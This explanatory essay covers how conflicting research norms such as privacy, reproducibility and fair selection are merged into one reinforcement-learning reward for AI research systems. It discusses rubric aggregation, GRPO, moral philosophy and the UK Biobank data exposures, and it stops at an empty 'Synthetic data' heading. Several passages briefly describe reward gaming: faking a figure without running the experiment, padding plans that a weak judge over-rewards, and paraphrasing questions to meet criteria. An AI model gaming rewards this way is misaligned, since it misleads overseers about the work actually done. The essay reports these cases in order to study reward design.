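# Resolving conflicts between research norms in a single reward signal

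## How a research process is turned into one score

An AI research system is a language model, usually with tools for searching the literature and running code, that does part of a scientist's work, such as planning studies, writing and running analyses, or drafting papers. Developers train some of these systems by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the kinds of attempt that scored well become more likely. Technical papers call the model in training the "policy".

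Scientists are expected to protect the people whose data they use, let others check their work, keep dangerous findings from those who would misuse them, and choose research subjects fairly. A developer who wants an AI system to follow these norms can include them in its reward. But the norms sometimes conflict, and the reward is a single number. For example, publishing a hospital dataset lets other scientists check a study but puts the patients' privacy at risk. The formula that combines these two effects into one score determines which norm gives way and by how much, even if the developer didn't intend it to.

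### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward scores the result of an attempt, such as a correct answer or a working program. A process reward scores how the attempt reached that result. In mathematical training, the two differ mainly in timing. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes outcome supervision as one reward at the end of an answer and process supervision as a reward at the end of every reasoning step. For research norms, what the reward scores matters more than when it is given. A single reward given at the end is still a process reward if it depends on how the system handled its data and whether it ran the experiment it reports.

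In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a model named Faraday to reproduce figures from published papers after removing the figures from the text. A pure outcome reward would compare the new figure with the original, and a model could earn it by drawing the expected curve without doing the experiment. A second AI agent therefore gets ten minutes to review Faraday's code, its version history and the full record of Faraday's actions, and it can run the code again. It then scores five dimensions from 0 to 1: visual match, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness of the experiment, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity, which means following instructions and not cheating. The reward is the average of the five scores, so integrity makes up a fifth of it. Falck and colleagues call it "convenient" to compress behaviour into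 a single number, but concede that a well-defined reward for the broad goal of research is hard, if not impossible, to write down.

### Rubrics, judges and aggregation rules

The usual tool for scoring work that has no single right answer is a rubric, a list of criteria. The work either meets or fails each criterion, though some systems give partial credit. A criterion often has a weight, a number that expresses its importance. A judge decides whether the work meets each criterion. The judge may be a person or a program, and in large-scale training it is nearly always another language model. An aggregation rule then combines these verdicts into one reward.

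*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rubric for a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. One criterion, with weight 5, requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents. Another, with weight 3, requires it to show its calculation steps, and a third, with weight 2, covers an explanation of what one of the lab values means. A language model wrote this rubric from a reference answer, and it wrote about 20,000 other rubrics for medical questions.

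They compared two ways of getting from such a list to a reward. In explicit aggregation the judge rules on each criterion separately and a formula does the rest:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable between a question with seven criteria and one with twenty. Some rubrics also give negative weights to behaviour the model should avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for this case, which divides by the total positive weight and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

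In implicit aggregation, the judge combines the criteria into one score without a formula. It receives the answer and the whole rubric, including labels such as "Essential" or "Optional", with instructions to consider all the criteria holistically. It returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to the range from 0 to 1. The judge decides in each case how much to lower the rating for a missed essential criterion, and whether meeting three optional ones makes up for it.

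Implicit aggregation gave the stronger results overall. On HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 clinical conversations and graded with physicians' own rubrics, it brought relative gains of up to 31% over a baseline in which the judge rated answers without any rubric. Gunjal and colleagues nonetheless leave the choice open, since fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune but are easier to interpret. Interpretability matters a lot when norms conflict, because anyone can see from an explicit formula how much a privacy violation counts relative to a failure of reproducibility. An implicit score also reflects some relative weight, but an outsider can only estimate it by running the judge on many cases, and it may shift from one case to the next.

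Weights matter when meeting one criterion means failing another. In one of their side experiments, removing the importance labels from the rubrics did no harm: the trained model scored 38.8% on a held-out part of HealthBench without the labels and 37.2% with them. A likely explanation is that the criteria in a medical rubric seldom conflict. An answer can state the right dose and also show the calculation, so a model that tries to meet every criterion gives much the same answers whatever the weights.

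A criterion's assigned weight can also differ from its actual effect on the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines this problem in judges that give graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Even a judge that can tell good work from bad on every criterion may separate the two by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another, so equally weighted criteria change the reward by unequal amounts. Converting each score to a yes or no removes the difference in margins but produces many ties.

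### Why training needs a single number

Reinforcement learning changes a model by making each of its attempts somewhat more or less likely. For each attempt, the algorithm computes the parameter adjustment that would make that attempt more likely, then multiplies the adjustment by a number whose sign determines whether the attempt becomes more or less likely. Each attempt gets only one such number because it cannot become both more and less likely. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that this is still true with a rubric, since the algorithm receives only the combined total of the criteria and not a separate signal for each.

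The most common method for rubric rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model in training answers the same prompt several times. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question; research systems tend to use fewer, and Faraday's training used eight. The judge scores every answer in the group, and each answer's reward then becomes an "advantage", its distance from the group's average measured in standard deviations:

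Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four research plans earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes plans like the last one more likely and plans like the first less likely, and the two in the middle have no effect.

Under this formula, only differences within the group affect the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when answers are marked simply right or wrong, the update is largest when the group splits evenly and vanishes when all the answers get the same mark. For a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, they give the share of groups that produce no update as 44% with groups of eight. Complete ties are rarer under a weighted rubric, but a single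 criterion can still tie. If all eight plans in a group violate patients' privacy, the privacy criterion lowers all eight rewards equally, subtracting the mean cancels it, and training proceeds as if the rubric did not mention privacy, however heavily the criterion is weighted. The reward can favour the norm only once the model produces at least one plan that respects it.

The other consequence comes from the division, which can make a small difference in a group of near-equals push the model as hard as a large one. If the four plans had earned 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.42, their advantages would have been the same as before. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender systems, proves that with fractional rewards, a suggestion that matches the choice of one person out of forty can receive the same advantage as one that matches the choice of all forty. This is a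 worst case, and one of the models in the study still trained well. But rubric rewards are fractional too, and in a group of otherwise equal plans, one minor criterion can decide which plan the model learns from. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division for related reasons.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, shows that adding rewards together too early loses information. Two attempts with the same total get the same advantage, however differently they earned it, so a plan strong on privacy and weak on openness is treated the same as one with the opposite strengths. *BalCapRL* instead compares attempts on each kind of reward separately, then adds the results. This preserves more information, but adding the results still requires some rule for trading one norm against another before the model is updated.

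### A rubric reward for research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) built the system closest to the subject here. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, they trained language models to write research plans. Nobody can carry out thousands of draft plans to see which ones work, and for medical studies with human subjects it would be unethical to try, so they took their criteria from published papers. For each paper, one language model extracted a research goal and fifteen candidate criteria for a good plan, and a second model selected the ten best. The machine-learning part of the training data alone contains 6,872 goals.

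The model in training is given only the goal and writes a plan of at most 750 words. The judge, a frozen copy of the model from before training, is also given the ten criteria and a reference solution. It first lists the plan's weaknesses, because without that step it was too lenient. Then, for each criterion, it checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. One is "No ethical issues", and the other six concern quality. They require that part of the plan to cover everything the criterion requires, explain concretely how to do the work, have no serious weaknesses, give good reasons for its choices, avoid needless expense and complexity, and fit with the rest of the plan.

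A plan meets a criterion only if the judge finds no violation of any guideline in the part of the plan that the criterion covers. The reward is the share of the ten criteria that the plan meets, minus 1 if the plan breaks the length limit or the required format. All ten criteria count equally, and none is specific to ethics, so an ethical problem affects the reward only if the judge notices it while checking one of the ten. GRPO then trains the model on this reward, comparing plans in groups of eight.

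To find out whether a higher reward meant better plans, Goel and colleagues had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from the trained model with plans from the original one. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of individual comparisons, give or take 5.3 points, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts also rated 84% of the rubric criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, which is reassuring because no human wrote the rubrics. The trained model won clearly on soundness and on meeting the stated requirements, but it won only 36.4% of comparisons on feasibility. Its plans had become more complicated, and the judge used in training had not detected this.

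Longer training made that weakness worse. After about 120 steps, the training judge's scores kept rising, but scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, began to diverge from them. Later plans had more unnecessary detail, which the weaker judge may have wrongly rewarded. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100.

Models' verdicts on such plans agree with experts' only weakly, though better than chance. Goel and colleagues had a jury of three leading models of the time compare the same pairs of plans as the experts. Agreement between the two majorities had a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure is for the easier question of which plan is better overall. On whether a plan meets a single criterion, kappa fell to between 0.13 and 0.16. The jury nearly always agreed when the experts found a criterion unmet,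 but only about a third of the time when they found it met. Noise of this kind partly averages out over ten criteria and thousands of plans, which is presumably why the training worked. It is a bigger problem when two norms conflict, because the ranking of two plans may then depend on a single verdict.

Under the ethics guideline, the judges check whether part of a plan has "any potential for negative consequences" or is ethically problematic, which combines privacy, safety and fairness in one question. The three models on the jury gave the same answer about nine times in ten or more, but their kappa was roughly 0.25 or lower. Goel and colleagues say this is because nearly all the plans were ethically sound. Judges who almost always answer "no issue" will agree most of the time even if they disagree about which plans are the exceptions. For the same reason, the model can't have learned much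 from this guideline, since GRPO uses only differences in score within a group. The jury scored the trained model about the same on ethics as the original.

Later work has kept the guidelines but changed how the score is calculated. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) adopt a general rubric from Goel and colleagues that includes ethical safety, but they score it separately. The reward is 0.7 times the share of goal-specific criteria met plus 0.3 times the share of general ones. An ethical failing that would have caused a particular criterion to count as unmet under the older rule now lowers the general score instead. Wang and colleagues also found that in earlier datasets between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria could be inferred from the question alone, so a model could raise its reward by paraphrasing the question.

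### A running example

An invented case lets us compare aggregation rules on the same facts. An AI system has to plan a study of a rare disease using hospital records. Its rubric has ten criteria with a total weight of 20. Privacy, with weight 5, requires that nobody outside the study can learn a patient's medical details. Three criteria have weight 3 each: reproducibility (outside researchers can rerun the analysis on the same data), fair selection (the study does not pick or leave out patients just for convenience) and statistical power (the study includes enough patients to detect the effect being studied).

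The remaining six criteria have weight 1 each. They are boilerplate criteria, meaning that standard wording, such as a paragraph on limitations or a promise to follow applicable regulations, can satisfy them without any change in how the research is done.

The system proposes three plans. Plan A publishes the patients' records with the code, so anyone can repeat the analysis and read the records. Plan B analyses the records inside a secure environment that outsiders cannot enter, and omits three of the standard statements. Plan C uses no patient records. It discusses the disease in general terms and includes every standard statement, but it has no analysis to rerun and no patients to select or count. The judge treats any criterion that a plan does not address as unmet.

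| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 5 | unmet | met | met |
| Reproducibility | 3 | met | unmet | unmet |
| Fair selection | 3 | met | met | unmet |
| Statistical power | 3 | met | met | unmet |
| Boilerplate criteria 1–3 | 1 each | met | met | met |
| Boilerplate criteria 4–6 | 1 each | met | unmet | met |

Each plan meets at least one criterion that each of the others fails, so the verdicts alone do not determine a ranking. Two people could accept every verdict in the table and still disagree about which plan the system should learn to write.

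## What it means for two research norms to conflict

Two norms conflict in a situation when each norm is satisfied by at least one available plan, but no available plan satisfies both. In the hospital study, Plan A lets outsiders rerun the analysis but exposes the patients. Plans B and C protect the patients but prevent outsiders from rerunning the analysis. If these were the only available plans, privacy and reproducibility would conflict.

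Philosophers define moral dilemmas in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* lists three features: a person ought to do each of two things, can do each, and cannot do both. The second feature would be missing if the hospital were about to delete its records, because no plan could then be reproducible and giving up privacy would gain nothing.

Many philosophers call a conflict a genuine dilemma only if neither requirement overrides the other. In Plato's example, someone has borrowed a weapon, and the owner, who has since gone out of his mind, wants it back. Nearly everyone agrees that preventing harm matters more than repaying the debt on demand, so this is not a genuine dilemma by that definition. It still counts as a conflict here, because a reward signal must be correct in easy cases too.

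Whether two norms conflict depends on the situation. The philosopher Ruth Marcus called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey them all. Privacy and openness are consistent in this sense, since a study of rainfall can satisfy both. A developer therefore can't find the conflicts in a rubric just by reading it.

Whether two norms conflict also depends on where the developer sets the thresholds. Adding more random noise to published patient records protects privacy better but makes the results harder to reproduce exactly, so at every noise level, improving one worsens the other. The norms conflict only if no noise level meets both the privacy threshold and the reproducibility threshold.

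### Conflicts that a better plan removes

A fourth plan might satisfy both norms in the hospital study. The records stay in the secure environment, outside researchers send in their code, and staff release the results after checking that they identify nobody. If the set of plans already includes one that satisfies privacy and one that satisfies reproducibility, adding another can remove a conflict but can't create one. Showing that the norms conflict means showing that no plan satisfies both, so a system that searches poorly will report conflicts that do not exist.

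Poor search also affects training. Suppose one attempt in fifty finds a plan that satisfies both norms. A group of eight attempts will contain such a plan only about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 73%. In the remaining groups every plan violates at least one norm, so training can only make one violation more likely than another. A reward that didn't penalize violations when the model reported a conflict would make matters worse, because the model could avoid the penalty by searching less.

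Someone must also decide which plans count as available. If cost and delay never rule a plan out, few conflicts remain, but if they rule plans out too easily, mere inconvenience counts as conflict. *The Belmont Report* (1979), a statement of research ethics by a US national commission, deals with this problem in studies where telling subjects everything would spoil the result. It lets researchers withhold information only if the study truly needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief the subjects. The commission told researchers to distinguish studies that disclosure would invalidate from studies in which it would "simply inconvenience the investigator".

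Some disputes concern a single norm. The commission considered whether prisoners should be able to volunteer for research. Respect for persons seems to require giving them the same opportunity as anyone else, but it also seems to require protecting them from the pressures of prison life. Giving that norm more weight in the reward would not help, since both sides appeal to it, so the developer would have to write a more precise criterion.

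People can also disagree when the norms do not conflict. A hospital's privacy officer and a journal editor may argue about Plan A only because neither has thought of letting outsiders send in code. Or their duties may conflict, because the officer must keep the records in the hospital and the editor must make sure they are released. Philosophers call this an interpersonal conflict, since each person has only one duty. An AI system that writes a single plan for both of them has both duties, so it faces an ordinary conflict of norms.

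### What an outweighed norm leaves owing

When two norms really conflict, at least one goes unsatisfied. The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave a classic account of the unsatisfied norm in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He called keeping a promise a "prima facie duty", meaning that it would be a person's actual duty if nothing else of moral importance were at stake. His list also included making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good, improving oneself and not harming others.

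None of these duties is absolute. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the promise in order to help accident victims. But suppose that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for another. Ross thought that the promise should still be kept, and that only a much greater difference could justify breaking it.

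Ross's test resembles a weighted sum, because the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Even the case of the 1,001 units fits a weighted sum, as long as the promise has a weight of its own in addition to the good it produces. But Ross could find no general rules for comparing the strength of duties. He thought that not harming people usually binds more strongly than helping them, and that promises bind strongly too. Beyond that, he thought people have to weigh the duties in each case using judgement he called "highly fallible", whereas a rubric with fixed weights sets their relative strength in advance.

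An outweighed duty also keeps some of its force. A person who rightly breaks a promise should still make it up to the other person somehow. The Embassy of Good Science's *Moral conflict and moral dilemma* gives the example of a scientist who must decide whether to name a minor contributor as an author. The authorship rules outweigh gratitude, but the scientist can still thank the contributor in the acknowledgements.

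Philosophers disagree about what this remainder proves. Bernard Williams and Marcus argued that if someone would rightly feel guilty whichever option they chose, they could not have avoided doing wrong. Opponents reply that the right feeling may be regret, which does not imply wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain, but she has done nothing wrong. People can also owe something without having done wrong. A coach who rightly picks one player over another should still encourage the one left out. If the opponents are right, a developer can accept a plan as the best one available and still require that it include amends.

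A single number can easily lose this remainder. Two versions of Plan A might both publish the patients' records, with only one warning the patients and offering help to anyone harmed. Unless a criterion covers this difference, both versions get the same reward. The developer could add 2 points for making amends, but only plans that violate privacy could earn them, so the net penalty for a violation would fall from 5 points to 3. It would be better to deduct 2 further points from plans that violate privacy and make no amends, so that the penalty is 7 points without amends and stays at 5 with them.

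Some violations may be irreparable. The philosopher Lisa Tessman distinguishes negotiable requirements from non-negotiable ones. Some other good can make up for violating a negotiable requirement, but violating a non-negotiable one imposes a loss that nobody should have to bear. For example, nobody can make a patient's diagnosis secret again once it is public. A developer who considers privacy non-negotiable should make it a critical criterion, meaning that success on other criteria should not make up for failing it.

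### Balancing principles that have no ranking

The Belmont commission named three principles. Respect for persons, the basis for informed consent, means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those less able to. Beneficence means doing no harm, and maximising possible benefits while minimising possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits, and it requires selecting subjects fairly.

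The commission did not rank these principles, whereas the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, puts the interests of research subjects above the search for new knowledge. *The Belmont Report* warns that its principles cannot always settle particular problems "beyond dispute", and that reviewers will rarely have quantitative methods for comparing risks with benefits. It does set one absolute rule, that brutal or inhumane treatment of subjects is never justified.

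Tom Beauchamp and James Childress built their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* around four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence and justice. As with Ross's duties, any of them can give way to another. When principles conflict, the decision-maker judges which matters more in the case at hand. Beauchamp and Childress insist that this balancing justifies a decision only if the decision-maker gives adequate reasons.

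Critics object that unguided balancing can support any verdict. Tomlinson, in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, takes examples from the 1994 edition of the textbook. Beauchamp and Childress conclude that a doctor was right to tell a patient his HIV test result even though he did not want to know it. They let a doctor temporarily withhold worrying but inconclusive findings from a patient who asks about a spinal test. They also side with a paralysed man who wants to disconnect his ventilator and die. They override autonomy in the first two cases and uphold it in the third, and Tomlinson argues that they merely assert the balance each time.

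Beauchamp and Childress answer this kind of criticism with conditions for overriding a norm. The reasons for acting on the overriding norm must be better than those for acting on the infringed one, and the aim must be realistically achievable. The infringement must be the least that will achieve the aim, with no morally preferable alternative available. The person responsible must also try to minimise its bad effects. Santa Clara University's *ethical case reasoning in behavioral health* gives a version of this list that also requires impartiality towards the people affected.

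Tomlinson replies that the first condition presupposes the judgement it is meant to guide, and that the other four only test whether the conflict is unavoidable. For example, Beauchamp and Childress oppose compulsory HIV tests before marriage partly because counselling and voluntary testing protect spouses and future children better. This is a good reason to choose the voluntary policy, but it is no help in deciding what to do when no such policy is available.

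Tomlinson seems to be right about this, but that point makes the four conditions more useful for training, because the judge can use them to check whether the model has searched hard enough. If outsiders could send in their code, Plan A would fail the test for alternatives, and nobody would have to weigh privacy against reproducibility.

If a plan passes, someone still has to decide which norm matters more. Beauchamp regards the need for judgement as "no imperfection in principles", because people must take responsibility for how they apply them. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that balancing requires a theory of what is good and bad for people, which the four-principle approach lacks. Ross had pointed out that people who aim only to produce the most good have a similar problem, because they too rely on opinion when they compare the value of knowledge and pleasure.

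A developer has to leave this judgement either to fixed weights or to a judge that balances the norms afresh for every plan.

### Whether one scale can measure every norm

Some philosophers argue that certain options do not fit on a single scale. Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh discuss the best-known argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025). The philosopher Ruth Chang named it the small-improvement argument. For two options P and Q, and a slightly improved version of P called P+, it runs:

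1. P is neither better nor worse than Q.
2. P+ is better than P.
3. P+ is not better than Q.
4. Therefore P is not better than Q, worse than Q or equally good.

Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist when neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice, but a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better. Research plans can be like this. Someone who can't choose between a very private plan and a very open one probably still won't be able to choose if the private plan's documentation becomes slightly clearer.

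One objection is that P may be better or worse than Q even though we don't know enough to tell. Another is that "better" is vague, like "bald". John Broome and others think that in borderline cases it is indeterminate which of the ordinary relations holds. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness.

Chang thinks such options are comparable and stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, but their fields are too different to call them equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor, and Chang finds it implausible that one small step along the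 series could make him incomparable.

Whichever view is right, giving each plan a single number can't satisfy all three premises. Premise 1 requires P and Q to have the same reward, because if their rewards differed, one would be higher. Premise 2 then gives P+ a higher reward than P, and so than Q, which contradicts premise 3. If the problem is ignorance, the reward may still rank the plans correctly. If it is vagueness, the ranking is one acceptable way of making the comparison precise. But if the plans are on a par or incomparable, the ranking implies a difference in value that does not exist.

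GRPO can magnify this difference, however small, because it divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Over many groups, the model could stop writing plans like Q even though nobody judged them worse than P.

For a single choice, the false precision may do little harm. The economist Amartya Sen has described a standard under which an option is justified if no alternative is better, so either plan would be justified. Using numbers also prevents a gradual decline over several choices. Someone who felt free to switch between unranked careers could move from music to a slightly worse legal career, then to a slightly worse musical one, and end up much worse off. A fixed score rules out such a series because the last career scores lower than the first.

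Two options can be compared for a particular purpose even when the values behind them lack a common measure. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a forum post about training models on human feedback, illustrates this with justice and mercy. Even if the two are incommensurable, a policy of proportional punishment can be better than a parking officer's act of mercy for achieving political legitimacy. A developer who states what the research plans are for can therefore compare more of them.

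There are four main ways to settle a conflict between norms. Weighing gives each norm a number and picks the plan with the highest total. Forbidding gives a plan a fixed low reward if it breaks a particular norm, whatever its other merits. Ranking puts the norms in order and uses a lower one only to choose between plans that tie on every higher one. Rewriting changes the norms, usually by adding conditions or exceptions, so that a single plan can satisfy them all.

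## Open data and reproducibility against privacy

As in the hospital study, medical researchers regularly have to choose between publishing records and locking them away. To reproduce an analysis, an outsider needs the data, the code that processed them, and the settings, such as the software versions and the starting "seed" for any random number generator. With all three, the outsider can run the same steps and should get the same numbers. Privacy requires that nobody can work out which record belongs to a particular participant. Code and settings need not reveal anything about patients, so the two norms conflict mainly over the data.

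### How re-identification works

Before sharing medical records, researchers usually "de-identify" them by removing names, addresses and health service numbers and giving each person an arbitrary code. Someone who already knows a few facts about a person can try to re-identify them by searching the dataset for records that match all of those facts. If only one record matches, it is probably that person's, and the searcher can read everything else in it.

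Suppose a dataset covers 500,000 people born over 30 years, half of them women. A man knows that a colleague is in it, that she was born in March 1956, and that she had her gallbladder removed on 14 May 2009. Thirty years contain 360 months, so about 694 of the 250,000 women were born in the same month as her. If one woman in ten has had the operation, about 69 remain. If those operations fall evenly over 20 years, or about 7,300 days, the expected number of other women with the same date is about 0.01, so the matching record is almost certainly hers. Even if he knew only the month of the operation, she would be the only match about three times in four.

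None of these facts is rare. Hundreds of women in the dataset share her month of birth and thousands have had the operation, but the combination is unique. The man does need to know that she took part, because otherwise the matching record might belong to another woman with the same history.

Rocher and Morley point out in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that individual health records are often unique, even in incomplete datasets. In 2019, Rocher and two other colleagues estimated that 15 demographic attributes could re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Removing names therefore does not necessarily make data anonymous under UK law. Under the regulator's guidance, data are still personal if someone could re-identify people using public sources and standard investigative techniques.

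Genetic data are almost by definition unique to a person, but a DNA sequence does not include a name. UK Biobank (2026), a charity that holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers, considers the practical risk of re-identification relatively small. An attacker would need a second copy of the person's sequence from a source that also identified them. But such sources exist, since many people have sent their DNA to ancestry companies, and UK Biobank advises participants to be careful about joining other large genetic databases.

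Movement data can also identify people. *Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026) describes a study called WristPrint, which re-identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of raw readings from a body-worn motion sensor. Related work on walking suggests that as few as ten steps may be enough. Here too the attacker needs a second recording with a name attached, which the maker of a fitness app might have.

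Nebeker and colleagues think this exposes a gap in funders' rules. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring the researchers it funds to share their scientific data, without anticipating that raw motion signals could identify people. Applicants submit a data-sharing plan, and the NIH allows them to limit sharing for ethical or legal reasons, so the policy does not force anyone to publish identifiable records. But researchers who believe their motion data are anonymous will see no reason to ask for a limit.

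### The UK Biobank exposures

UK Biobank opened its data to researchers in 2012, and more than 22,000 of them in 60 countries have since used it. For the first twelve years, approved researchers could download de-identified records to their own computers. They signed a contract not to pass the records on and to delete everything when the project ended.

Scientific journals increasingly required authors to publish their analysis code. Most authors used GitHub, a website that stores code and keeps a history of every change, and some uploaded participants' records along with the code. This is easy to do by accident, because a data file may sit in the same folder as the program, or a notebook (a document that mixes code with its output) may contain a table of patients printed during testing. Deleting the file later does not remove the records, because the earlier version stays in the history.

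UK Biobank first found its participants' data uploaded online in 2022, and it found more uploads as journals encouraged more researchers to share code. On 14 March 2026, the Guardian reported that one file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for about 413,000 participants. Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank issued 80 legal notices demanding the removal of data from GitHub. The reporters also re-identified a volunteer, with her consent, from her month of birth and an operation.

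Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, replied in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (2026) that after 14 years there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". He added that the test was not a failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer had given the reporters the facts they used. But relatives and colleagues often know such facts and could run the same search without asking her. The campaign group medConfidential similarly argued in *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* that de-identification stops you from finding a stranger but still lets you read the record of someone you know about.

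The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who recognises a neighbour in a downloaded file leaves no trace and has no reason to tell UK Biobank. Still, 14 years without a reported victim suggests that few people have tried to identify participants, or at least that few have used what they learned.

UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* required researchers to check their old repositories for participant data and register every public code account they hold by 30 April 2026. Since that date, they must also run an audit tool on new files before posting them. UK Biobank searches the main code-sharing sites every day and can permanently ban offenders.

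A different kind of leak came to light two weeks before that deadline, on 14 April, when an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was offering participants' records on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered consultancy or summary statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual records, and one of these described data on all 500,000 participants. In two cases, the hospital concerned said an unregistered person had used a registered researcher's account. Nobody has fully explained the third. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

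These records came from a system that UK Biobank had designed to prevent their removal. In 2024 it had stopped nearly all downloads and moved researchers to its cloud-based Research Analysis Platform to analyse the data. Researchers could not export the original files, but they could export their results, which journals need, and no system checked whether a results file contained patients' records. UK Biobank believes that the people behind the listings modified the records and then exported them.

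UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, and in June its oversight committee published nine recommendations, including a check on everything that leaves the platform. An expert told the Science Media Centre that the committee's investigation was "absolutely" good and comprehensive, but medConfidential, in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, said it was neither comprehensive nor forensic. The committee concedes that it relied heavily on accounts from the institutions involved, which it had little chance to verify.

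The closure lasted longer than UK Biobank first expected. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Collins planned a phased reopening from September, at first without downloads of results, but users were still waiting in mid-September. A notice for the University of Manchester's 16 December meeting, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), describes a staged reopening. UK Biobank has also paused applications for new projects and hopes to resume them in late 2026.

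Rocher and Morley argue that leaks also threaten openness in the long run, because people who lose trust withdraw their data. England abandoned a planned database of family doctors' records in 2016 after 1.5 million people opted out. At UK Biobank, only 158 of roughly 425,000 contactable participants had confirmed by 22 May that they were withdrawing. So far, most of the harm has fallen on the researchers who lost access.

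### The avoidable conflict and the real one

The conflict behind the GitHub uploads was avoidable, because the journals wanted code, which researchers could have shared without the records. The oversight committee observes that if the records stay on the platform, researchers who post their code have no data to post with it, and the issue "resolves itself". OpenSAFELY's *Onboarding new users* shows that this can work. OpenSAFELY is a secure platform for analysing English health records. It publishes the code from all its past projects and checks the results that leave the platform.

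Old copies are harder to deal with because about 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted the UK Biobank records they downloaded, and any of them could still upload a file by mistake. Code can also contain a little data, such as the ID number of a patient whose faulty record the author wanted to skip.

Reproducibility conflicts with privacy when it means getting the same numbers. Readers can check the method from the published code, for example whether the study left out patients who died early. But to find out whether the code produces the published result, or whether half the diagnoses in the data were wrong, someone has to run the code on the records.

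The details needed to rerun a study exactly are often the ones that identify individuals. Suppose the dataset in the gallbladder example gave only the decade of each birth and the year of each operation. About 417 women would match the colleague's description, and the man could not tell which record was hers. But nobody could use that version to rerun a study of whether patients recover faster from operations in summer.

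The sale listings are evidence about how well a secure environment works when nobody checks what leaves it. A developer should not count them as evidence that open science endangers patients, because the sellers were not trying to make anybody's study reproducible.

### Secure environments and managed access

Several options lie between publishing everything and giving nobody access. A researcher who follows the European Commission's principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" would look for the most open one that still protects the patients. The two most common are secure environments, which control where people use the records, and managed access, which controls who may use them. UK Biobank uses both.

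With both in place, an outside researcher can in principle rerun an analysis on the original records and get the original numbers, but fewer people are eligible to do so. UK Biobank requires an institution to have a track record in health research and to sign a non-negotiable contract, and each researcher must be affiliated with a recognised research organisation. A retired statistician who suspects an error in a paper would probably not qualify. Since April 2026, newcomers have been unable to apply, even if they are well qualified.

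Checking what leaves the environment is expensive, and protecting privacy removes detail from published results. UK Biobank estimates that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system. It also tells researchers to suppress very small numbers in published results, or round them to a multiple of at least five. This hardly matters for a common disease, but in the rare-disease study an outsider might be unable to tell whether a rerun matched the original or differed by two patients.

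Everyone also depends on one platform. When it closed, researchers lost access in the middle of their analyses, and nobody could use it to reproduce results. A criterion for whether outsiders can rerun an analysis should therefore specify which outsiders, how long they would wait, and what happens if the host withdraws access.

### Synthetic data

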